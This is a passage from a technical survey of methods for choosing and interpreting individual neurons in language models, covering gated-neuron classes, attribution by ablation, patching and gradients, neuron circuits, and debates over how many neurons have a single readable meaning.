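None of the models in those counts uses gated neurons. In a gated model, the skew doesn't separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons, because a negative activation reverses a neuron's effect. For example, neuron 30.10972 of OLMo-7B promoted "when" at its strongest activation in the sample, which was −6.1, even though its output weights oppose that token, as a suppression neuron's would.

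Gerstner and Schütze tried to guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its weights. An input that opens the gate will usually make the activation positive if the gate weights and linear input weights point in similar directions, and negative if they point in opposite directions. Using this rule, they counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, mostly in the final layers. They describe the rule as "not very trustworthy". In most neurons the two sets of weights are nearly at right angles, so their directions are weak evidence of the sign.

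The rule can fail even when the weights clearly point in opposite directions. In neuron 31.9634, the cosine between them is −0.72, so the activation should usually be negative. The neuron's output weights oppose "again", so a negative activation would promote that word. But the neuron often activates positively, which suppresses "again", and its strongest activation was +5.1. Researchers therefore have to run the model on text to find out whether a gated neuron usually promotes or suppresses a word, which removes part of the method's main advantage. Results from OLMo-7B support the finding that neurons with readable outputs are concentrated near the end of the model, but the counts can't confirm that suppression becomes more common than promotion there.

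Gerstner and Schütze mainly proposed classifying gated neurons by how their output weights relate to their input weights. They set the boundary between aligned and unaligned weights at a cosine similarity of 0.5, ignoring the sign for the gate.

| Output weights compared with linear input weights | Output aligned with gate | Output not aligned with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
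| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects. Neuron 28.4737, for instance, promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review". A depletion neuron removes some of what it detects. Conditional enrichment and depletion neurons do the same, but only when the gate also detects something else. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unrelated to either input.

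Across 12 gated models, including Llama 3.1 8B, neurons in the early-middle layers tended towards enrichment and those in the last layers towards depletion. This resembles the shift from prediction to suppression, but depletion differs from suppression because it depends on what a neuron reads as well as what it writes, and the direction the neuron removes need not match any token. In GPT-2, by contrast, depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers.

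The classes cover every neuron, so researchers can use them to make a selection based on output weights more varied. For their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze took one neuron from each class, in five cases the one with the highest kurtosis. All six had readable outputs but activated in very different contexts. The "these" neuron, for example, activates when the model predicts words like "today" or "nowadays" rather than "these", apparently to allow for the phrase "these days".

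### Separating several themes in one neuron

Many neurons score low on kurtosis, and one possible reason is that their output weights combine several sets of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose a way to separate them, which they call ROTATE. It searches for a vector *v* that has high kurtosis over the vocabulary but still resembles the neuron's weight vector *w*. It does so by minimising

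loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards vectors that single out a few tokens, the second penalises vectors that stray from *w*, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens that stood out most and searches again, so that the next vector must focus on different tokens. It also masks a few poorly trained tokens whose vectors have extreme lengths, because the search would otherwise keep returning to them. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each set of weights and call each resulting vector a vocabulary channel.

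They tested the method on 100 randomly drawn neurons per layer, in two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In one test, they removed a channel from a neuron's output weights, inserted the altered vector into the model and had the model generate words from it. The channel's tokens appeared 87 to 90 percent less often than with the original vector. When they removed a different channel of the same neuron instead, those tokens appeared 14 to 24 percent more often on average, though the results varied widely. The channels therefore seem to be separable parts of the weights. However, the test only examines what the model generates from an isolated weight vector, so it doesn't measure how the neuron affects predictions in ordinary text.

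Avrahamy and colleagues also applied the method to the gate weights, to see whether channels explain when a neuron fires. A language model described each channel and wrote texts to match the description. For 71 percent of the channels in layer 18 of Llama and 58 percent in layer 22, the neuron activated more on the matching texts than on unrelated ones. The best alternative used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into many learned directions, and reached 49 and 46 percent. They report above-chance results in late layers too, but their main tests stop at layer 22 of 32, well before the layers where suppression neurons dominate.

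The paper also offers some support for kurtosis as a sign of readability. Among neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. But the single-concept neurons were already known for readable vocabulary projections, so this result is partly expected. It also doesn't show how many high-kurtosis neurons represent a single concept.

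### Describing neurons by their outputs

Output weights can also help describe a neuron that a researcher has chosen another way. Automatic descriptions have usually relied on the passages that activate a neuron. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that steering a model requires knowing how a unit affects the output. One of its methods, VocabProj, bases the description on the top tokens of the unit's vocabulary projection. Combining input-based and output-based descriptions gave the best results in both of the paper's evaluations, which suggests that they are complementary. Output-based descriptions also helped find inputs that activate some sparse autoencoder directions that had seemed inactive.

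Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions built from vocabulary channels with those that Choi and colleagues had generated from top-activating passages. They used a language model to judge which description better explained activations of 150 random neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. The judge chose the channel-based description 63 to 69 percent of the time on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where one would expect descriptions based only on the strongest activations to do worst. The margin was smaller on the top 100 passages.

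These descriptions came from channels in the gate and linear input weights, which determine when a neuron fires, and the judge considered only activations. The result therefore shows that vocabulary projection can help explain what triggers a neuron, but not that it better explains the neuron's effect. The method finds the channels from weights alone, but the descriptions also depend on text, because the language model that wrote them was also given passages that matched each channel.

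### Readable neurons and important neurons

Selecting by output weights picks the neurons that are easiest to interpret and ignores how often they fire. For example, a neuron that adds 2 to the logits of years on one input token in 100,000 would rank near the top by kurtosis. A neuron that shifts the logits of hundreds of unrelated tokens by 0.1 on every input token would rank near the bottom, although it probably changes far more predictions. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze could assign a role based on output weights to only 2,735 of 352,256 neurons, or 0.8 percent. That share depends on their cutoffs, because they fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance.

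A researcher can easily account for how strongly each neuron fires by running the model on ordinary text and multiplying the neuron's scores by its activations. This gives the neuron's direct effect on the logits for real predictions. It requires a dataset, but only to weigh neurons the researcher has already found. It would also show whether a neuron in a gated model is promoting or suppressing a token, which depends on the sign of its activation.

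The objection about readability is harder to answer. The best reply is that a criterion that ignores output weights leads to the same kind of neuron. Gurnee and colleagues identified universal neurons purely by whether they activate on the same inputs in every training run, and nearly all the universal neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. If readable outputs were only a convenience for researchers, we would have no reason to expect this overlap. But universal neurons are a small minority, so the overlap supports studying the neurons the method selects without showing that the rest matter less. That may be enough for a study of how a model handles a particular set of tokens, such as years, but not for a claim about what late neurons do in general.

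## Choosing neurons by their effect on the prediction

Researchers usually study neurons to find out how a model arrived at a particular output, so the obvious way to score a neuron is by how much the output would change without it. Neither the neuron's activation nor its output weights measure this alone, because a strongly active neuron may have output weights that barely affect the tokens in question, and a neuron whose output weights promote the right token may be inactive on the prompt. For neurons before the last layer, an effect score can also include the neuron's effects through later layers.

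A ranking by effect, unlike a ranking by activation, doesn't depend on how a neuron's weights are scaled. The effect's sign is also meaningful. It is positive if the neuron helped the chosen token, whichever of the neuron's poles was active.

The ranking depends on the chosen output, since a neuron that affects one output may not affect another. A common choice is the difference between two logits, such as those of "is" and "are". The table lists the main methods, roughly from the most compute to the least. Ablation and patching measure the effect, and the other three estimate it.

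| Method | Score for each neuron | Cost of scoring every neuron on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Change in the output when the activation becomes zero or its average | One run of the model per neuron |
| Patching | Change in the output when the activation takes its value from another prompt | One run per neuron, plus one for the other prompt |
| Integrated gradients | Change in activation times the average slope of the output along the way | Several forward and backward passes |
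| Relevance propagation | Share of the output, passed back layer by layer | One forward pass and one modified backward pass |
| Activation times gradient | Activation times the slope of the output at that activation | One forward and one backward pass |

### Ablation and patching

The exact methods can disagree because they compare the neuron's activation with different replacement values. For example, the steady neuron from the earlier table activates at 2 or 4, with a mean of 3. If it is at 4 on the prompt, replacing its activation with zero removes 4 units of its output, including a constant part that later layers may rely on. Replacing it with the mean removes 1 unit. Patching in its activation from a similar prompt where it is also at 4 changes nothing. Patching therefore isolates whatever makes the model treat two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", differently.

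The main drawback is the amount of computation. Llama 3.1 8B would need 458,752 runs for a single prompt, so *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) used an estimate. Measuring a late neuron takes much less computation, because nothing before it changes. For a neuron in the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding need repeating, so a study of that layer could measure every neuron exactly.

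Even when a neuron's effect is measured exactly, it can be too small to rank. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated single neurons in a model with 250,880 of them and measured the change in its prediction error on step-by-step reasoning. The median change was 0.000024, about a quarter of that produced by a sham disturbance the size of a rounding error. Rankings from different parts of the data did not agree. But an average over many tokens can hide a neuron's large effect on a few of them, so the problem should be less severe for a single, well-chosen prediction.

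### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

In 2023, a team at a 48-hour hackathon used patching to study how GPT-2 decides between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word that follows, which the model has not yet produced. The team could not find a suitable prompt for GPT-2 Small, so they moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Given a prompt about picking an apple, the larger model gave the token " an" (with its leading space) a probability of 64 percent. When the team replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model predicted " a" instead.

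They then reran the lemon prompt many times, each time restoring one part of the model to its state in the apple run, and measured how much of the original logit difference between " an" and " a" this recovered. Among the MLPs, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Since GPT-2 depends on the MLP in layer 0 for almost everything, they focused on layer 31 and restored its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50 percent of the difference. Restoring the whole layer recovered 49 percent, so the other neurons contributed nothing on balance.

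To test whether the neuron has this effect more generally, the team ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly neuron 892 activated, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output weights also favoured " an" far more than any other neuron's did.

Only the patching shows cause and effect, though, and it covers a single pair of prompts. The trend across the 10 million tokens was noisy, perhaps because other neurons also promote " an". The text contained " an" about 12,000 times, but the model made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times. It was also unclear why restoring layer 31 recovered only half the difference, when the intermediate predictions suggested that this layer was responsible for nearly all of it. The team thought a later MLP might be pushing the prediction back towards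 " a".

The neuron explains how the model outputs "an" but not how it computes that a word beginning with a vowel is likely to follow. Patching suggested that information about "apple" reaches the end of the prompt through attention in layer 26, but the team did not trace it from there to the neuron.

### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Let *m(a)* be the output of interest as a function of one neuron's activation *a*, with the rest of the prompt fixed. Ablating the neuron to zero changes the output from *m(a)* to *m(0)*. The gradient *m′(a)* is the slope of *m* at the actual activation. If *m* were a straight line, moving from *a* to zero would change it by −*a* × *m′(a)*, so

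m(a) − m(0) ≈ a × m′(a)

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It takes little computation because one backward pass, the same calculation that developers use to train models, gives the slope for every neuron at once. To estimate the effect of patching instead, researchers multiply the slope by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. In the example of "key" and "keys" from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to singular and plural subjects and the prediction is sensitive to that difference.

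For a neuron in the last layer, the estimate is exact if the output is a logit and the scale *s* stays fixed. In that case, *m* is a straight line, and activation times gradient equals the direct logit effect.

The approximation fails when the slope changes between *a* and zero. Suppose a neuron adds 6 to a token's logit, all but one of the other tokens have negligible probability, and the output of interest is the token's probability. If the two main tokens have equal logits without the neuron, it raises the probability from 50 to 99.8 percent. But the probability curve is almost flat at 99.8 percent, so activation times gradient gives an effect of only 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose the token's logit is 6 below the other token's without the neuron, and the neuron makes them equal. The true effect is the same size, but the curve is steepest at 50 percent, so the estimate is an impossible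 150 points.

Using the logit difference as the output solves this problem, since the neuron adds 6 in both cases. It doesn't help with nonlinearities inside the model. *AtP* (2024) describes how attention can saturate in the same way, which can make the approximation miss components that feed into it. It addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only what comes after.

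These errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between model components and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to the layers after the component rather than to the component's own activation function. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's activation function made the estimates worse.

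Zhang and Wang propose checking each estimate by computing the next term of the Taylor series, which depends on how fast the slope is changing, and dividing it by the estimate. A ratio near or above 1 means the estimate is unreliable. In the example of the nearly flat curve, the ratio is about 3, so the check catches the error. It would miss the error in the other example, because the slope isn't changing at exactly 50 percent and the error comes entirely from later terms. Adding the next term to the estimate takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. For large changes, they repeat the correction in several small steps, which reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82 percent.

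### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between a starting value and the actual activation, then multiplies that average by the total change in activation. With enough points and one neuron moving at a time, the result equals the exact effect, but this takes even more computation than ablation. To score all neurons in a few passes, researchers have to move many of them together, and the scores then include interactions between neurons.

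The extra steps make a large difference on some tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested how well top-ranked attention heads and whole MLPs could reproduce a model's behaviour. On four arithmetic tasks, activation times gradient scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. On subject-verb agreement, the two methods scored nearly the same.

Relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the components of each layer, working backwards. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find language-specific neurons and states the basic rule that total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next. In the version called RelP, researchers make most of the model linear for the backward pass by fixing three quantities at the values they took on the prompt: the scale in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) in Swish.

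A gated neuron needs one more adjustment because it multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. With the Swish factor fixed, doubling the stream would quadruple the activation, so multiplying the stream by the gradient would count the neuron's output twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication.

### How well estimates match measured effects

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) compared estimated and measured effects for randomly chosen neurons in seven models. They shifted a neuron's activation up and down in steps of 0.2, recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question, and fitted a straight line to the results. The line's slope was the measured effect per unit of activation. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the probability changed almost linearly for about 95 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B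 and 65 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

The gradient predicted the size of the measured slopes well, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the models, but often got the sign wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the signs included was only 0.01, compared with 0.51 for integrated gradients. Zhao and colleagues' method, NeurGrad, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation, which raised the correlation to 0.73. NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds per calculation in Llama 2 7B, while integrated gradients took 19 seconds. Integrated gradients had a smaller average error than NeurGrad in Llama 3.1 8B.

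It is puzzling that the gradient needs a sign correction, because it is by definition the slope for small shifts and should already have the right sign. The experiment may have counted any shift away from zero as positive, even when the activation was negative. The correction would then only adapt the gradient to that convention. In any case, activation times gradient already includes this correction, because a negative activation reverses the sign of the product.

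The approximation fits random neurons well, but it may not fit the neurons that researchers select. A typical neuron changes the probability so little that almost any curve would look straight over that range. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation and found that the relationship became less linear with larger shifts. Researchers select the neurons with the largest estimated effects, and the approximation is least reliable for large effects.

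Researchers therefore usually use the estimate to shortlist neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard routine of scoring all neurons, keeping those with the highest scores and intervening on them to check the estimates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses RelP in this way. The check can identify neurons whose scores were too high, but not those left off the list because saturation made their scores too low.

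### A circuit of about 100 neurons

Arora and colleagues used effect scores to find circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They departed from earlier practice by scoring neuron activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, and by replacing integrated gradients with RelP. The first change accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier.

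Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", they measured the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for each of four sentence types, and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so even a five-token phrase has more than two million candidates.

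A good circuit had to pass two tests. When the researchers replaced all MLP activations outside the circuit with their averages, the logit difference had to stay close to its original value. When they replaced only the circuit's activations, the difference had to fall about as far as it did when they replaced every MLP activation. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly.

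They also compared neurons with the learned units of sparse autoencoders. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder units with integrated gradients, but about the same size with RelP, which needed only one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons also compared well with autoencoder units in two Gemma 2 models. These results weaken the case for replacing neurons with learned units, at least for a simple grammatical task in which attention keeps working normally.

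For sentences like the one about the secretaries, seven of the eight highest-scoring neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb were in late layers (29 to 31). At the subject noun, the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 12 to 25.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed relevant. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say Austin" group consisted of three neurons in layers 30 and 31. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states.

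They then scaled one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation on all 50 questions. In most cases, this could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The effect across many questions is more convincing than the grouping, which depended on the researchers' judgement. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these scored highly on every dataset, so even an effect score doesn't select only task-specific neurons.

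### Would sorting find influential neurons anyway?

One objection to all these results is that the top-ranked members of a very large set will look impressive whatever the set contains. A reader raised it about an exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, which has 239,616 neurons. The researcher had ranked neurons by activation difference times gradient. In one experiment, the model repeated a question about lock-picking instead of answering it. Copying in the activations of the top 100 neurons from a prompt that the model did answer moved the relevant logit difference by 11.06, while random neurons moved it by 0.05. The reader argued that even if neurons were random, sorting by gradient should produce a small set with a large effect.

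Sorting alone should produce a large advantage over random neurons. If 239,616 scores followed a bell curve around zero, the top 100 would average about 3.6 standard deviations above zero and add up to about 360 standard deviations. The total for 100 random neurons would typically be within about 10 standard deviations of zero.

The researcher answered that the score used more than the gradient. Many neurons with high gradients hardly changed between the prompts, many that changed a lot had tiny gradients, and neither kind changed the answer. But even a better score only sorts the neurons. The researcher also said that the selected neurons were easier to read because their activations had sharper peaks, an average of 7.95 standard deviations versus 4.13 for all neurons. This claim is more specific, but neurons with larger activation differences also tended to have sharper peaks. Comparing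 the selected neurons with others that had equally large differences but small gradients would show whether the gradient contributes anything.

A researcher could settle the main dispute, over whether neurons are meaningful units, by ranking random mixtures of neurons with the same score. Rotating each layer's activations at random would produce these mixtures. The researcher would then patch the top 100 mixtures and the top 100 neurons on prompts not used in the ranking. If neurons are meaningful units, the top neurons should have a much larger effect than the top mixtures; otherwise, the two sets should have similar effects.

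Arora and colleagues' comparison comes close to this test. They took the coordinates of an MLP's output, which are also mixtures of neurons, ranked them by the same method, and tested them on new sentences. The circuits needed about a hundred times as many output coordinates as neurons. The comparison is imperfect because each layer has 4,096 output coordinates and 14,336 neurons, but ranking alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

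It also matters whether the selected neurons are specific to the behaviour. Yamamoto and colleagues looked for neurons that support cultural knowledge in six models. They scored each neuron on multiple-choice items, subtracted its score on the same items with the questions removed, and discarded neurons that merely responded to country names. Silencing the remaining neurons, fewer than 1 percent of the total, reduced performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30 percent but had little effect on general language tasks. Most of these neurons were in early and middle layers, so a ranking across the whole model may leave out almost all late neurons.

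In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether selected neurons keep their role on new text. They scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by activation times gradient on 10 million prompts, grouped those that repeatedly scored highly together, and tested the groups on another 10 million. After "an", one group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means that the probabilities did not change. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

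Those six neurons are in layers 2 to 14. Shilov and colleagues left the last two layers out of their search because high scores there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even for a single prompt. If so, a short list of top-scoring neurons will cover less of what happens in those layers than in earlier ones.

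## Sampling neurons at random or describing all of them

The searches covered so far keep only the few top-ranked neurons, often around 1 percent of a model's total. Studying those neurons can't show whether the rest are just as readable or not readable at all.

A random sample avoids this problem because every neuron has the same chance of being in it. The share of sampled neurons with one clear meaning estimates the share in the whole model, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. Describing every neuron removes that margin. Both approaches also give researchers a baseline for judging a ranking. If 70 percent of random neurons have a clear meaning, finding that 70 percent of the top-ranked ones do is no evidence that the ranking favors neurons with clear meanings.

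Someone still has to decide what each neuron means and how strict to be about it. In two counts of the same model, made three years apart, the share of neurons judged readable was 1.7 percent and 70 percent.

### OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

The first count comes from the 2023 project in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers. The procedure had three steps for each neuron:

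1. GPT-4 received passages on which the neuron activated strongly, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some passages, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The team compared the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially the correlation between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description.

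A neuron with one meaning and a description that is too broad can get the same score as a neuron with two unrelated meanings. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains ten years, and a neuron activates at 10 on the five that are years of birth and at zero everywhere else. If the description is "years", GPT-4 will predict a high activation on all ten, and the score will be 0.69. If another neuron activates at 10 on five years and on five names of fish, and its description mentions only the years, the score will also be 0.69.

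Over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI considered most of the well-described neurons not very interesting.

GPT-4's limitations partly explained the low scores. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. More capable models wrote better descriptions on average, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4. OpenAI also acknowledged that some neurons might be impossible to describe briefly, because they represent either many distinct concepts or a single concept that people have no word for. Researchers could not tell from the scores how many neurons were of this kind.

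A high score did not guarantee a good description either. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* independently tested the descriptions and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence. The descriptions also left out how a neuron affects the output. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

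The project covered every neuron, but GPT-4 based its descriptions only on strong activations. The data OpenAI released also include random passages from several ranges of activation and a completely random set, alongside the top-activating passages for each neuron, according to the project's code notes as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Other researchers can therefore check the descriptions against ordinary text.

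### Cammarata's recount

OpenAI credits the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons to Nick Cammarata, who later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. On 15 October 2026, he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread the evidence for messy neurons, including his own. Using current AI tools, he estimated that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

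The essay also describes a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, which examined neuron poles rather than whole neurons. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

"One main job" is a broad category. Cammarata thinks that a neuron often starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He would treat this as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. The rival explanation is superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur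 together. A person who looks hard enough should find a link between a neuron's meanings if they came from recursive generalisation, but there may be no link if they came from superposition.

Cammarata's best examples are neurons that seemed to be arbitrary mixtures until he looked more closely. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both. Another neuron, from the image model InceptionV1, had become a standard example of mixing because it responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects pointed, V-like shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A response to rounded shapes would have counted against his explanation. However, a few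 successes don't show how often a closer look finds a link.

The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), notes that the essay separates observations from proposed explanations and speculation, and leaves the details of the language-model experiments to a companion paper. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an interpretable basis* on Goodfire's website. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token. Shilov and colleagues, who also work with Goodfire, cite the paper as evidence that the model's computation is sparse in neurons, meaning that a small share of them accounts for most of the computation. They add that the paper's concise descriptions can predict and simulate strong activations.

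Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activations is more demanding than asking whether the neuron's examples seem related, because a vague description can fit all the examples and still be useless for predicting new ones. But a description that predicts strong activations may not predict weak ones, which are far more common.

### Why 1.7 percent and 70 percent are not comparable

The later figure for the share of readable neurons in GPT-2 XL is forty times the earlier one. The model did not change between the counts, so any increase must come from how people studied it. The two counts also measured different things, so the figures are not directly comparable.

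The 2023 score measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asked in 2026 whether a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron could easily have one main meaning and still score low if GPT-4 had described it badly, like the birth-year neuron in the example above. The 1.7 percent figure also depends on a cutoff. That cutoff was probably below 0.8, because 1.7 percent amounts to about 5,200 neurons, several times the number that OpenAI reported at 0.8 or above.

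The effort per neuron differed too. GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons in an automated process. A researcher with newer tools and only 500 neurons to study had time to go back to the puzzling ones and could, for example, translate Bengali text.

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, since it would shift the 2026 result by only about four percentage points. A researcher could separate the other causes by writing new descriptions for the same 500 neurons and scoring them with the 2023 method. Any improvement over the old scores would come from better descriptions, and the rest of the gap from the more lenient standard.

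The 70 percent for GPT-2 XL and the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B are not directly comparable either, because the Qwen figure counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A plain neuron like GPT-2's has hardly any negative side, so counting poles would be nearly the same as counting neurons. In Qwen, a neuron with one meaning on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two clean poles rather than one mixed neuron. If 10 percent of poles fail the standard, between 10 and 20 percent of neurons have at least one failing pole.

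### How strict should "one meaning" be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

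Cammarata anticipates part of this objection in the essay. He argues that a neuron's meanings are grouped together because the network treats them as similar, and that "polysemantic", the usual word for a neuron with several meanings, often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. This is a reasonable warning against giving up early. But almost any two things have something in common, so a judge who keeps looking for a link will usually find one.

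The interpretation of earlier counts depends heavily on the rule for merging meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the history of these ideas, reports that the neurons Geva and colleagues sampled at random in their 2020 study had an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. This is evidence of mixed neurons if the patterns are unrelated, but it could support Cammarata's view if they are offshoots of one another.

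Errors by the judge can also distort the result by much more than the sampling margin. Suppose that only half the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. A judge that recognises 90 percent of these but also finds a main meaning in half of the others will report 70 percent, however large the sample is.

The best check would be to mix in units that have no reason to be readable, such as random combinations of neurons, without telling the judge which are which. If the judge found one main meaning in 60 percent of the combinations, then finding one in 70 percent of neurons would be only weak evidence that neurons are special. Researchers made a similar comparison in image models in 2013 and found that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations. Cammarata blames poor tools for much of the early evidence, so the comparison is worth repeating with better ones.

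A fixed test with a known chance level also helps. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) drew 100 neurons at random from a model designed to keep only a few neurons active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top-activating passages, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was inactive. The average accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was a relative improvement of 43 percent over an ordinary model with similar prediction error, which implies about 61 percent for that model. Because both models were scored on the same test, the difference between them doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as one meaning. But the active passages favoured strong activations, so the test was easier than sorting ordinary text would be.

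A neuron's description can score well on this kind of test even when the neuron responds to several kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, examines three neurons in layer 16 of a very small Gemma 3 model. Their descriptions scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron with the highest score responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and the one that scored 0.79 responded to chemical, biological and software-related passages. Three illustrative neurons can't show how common this is.

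Under OpenAI's scoring, a description can also score well while leaving out some of the tokens that activate a neuron. In the earlier example, if seven of the ten activating tokens were years and the other three were names of fish, a description that mentioned only years would still score 0.82.

### What a partial description leaves out

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the standard. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which might be part of a dangerous plan when it activates together with one that represents socks, and knowing the main meaning of both neurons would not reveal the plan.

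Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another. As researchers describe more of the network, an incorrect description of one neuron should increasingly conflict with what they know about its neighbours. He therefore expects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about most. This argument favours describing every neuron over sampling, because a sample of 500 contains few connected neurons. The strongest version of the idea is that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative.

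The results so far don't show that readable neurons add up to complete explanations. The groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on only 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. They caution that their method probably misses some groups, so 10.3 percent isn't an upper limit. They labeled the groups with a language model and warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

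*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, concedes that Cammarata may be right about his breakthrough but wrong about what it means. That seems the fairest reading for now. It is quite possible that most neurons have one main meaning and that this is still not enough to predict what a model will do.

### What 500 neurons can show about late layers

The margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* neurons is approximately

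margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95 percent of samples give a result within this margin of the true share. With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 500, the margin is 4 percentage points. The margin hardly depends on the size of the model, so 500 random neurons would give the same margin for a model with millions of neurons.

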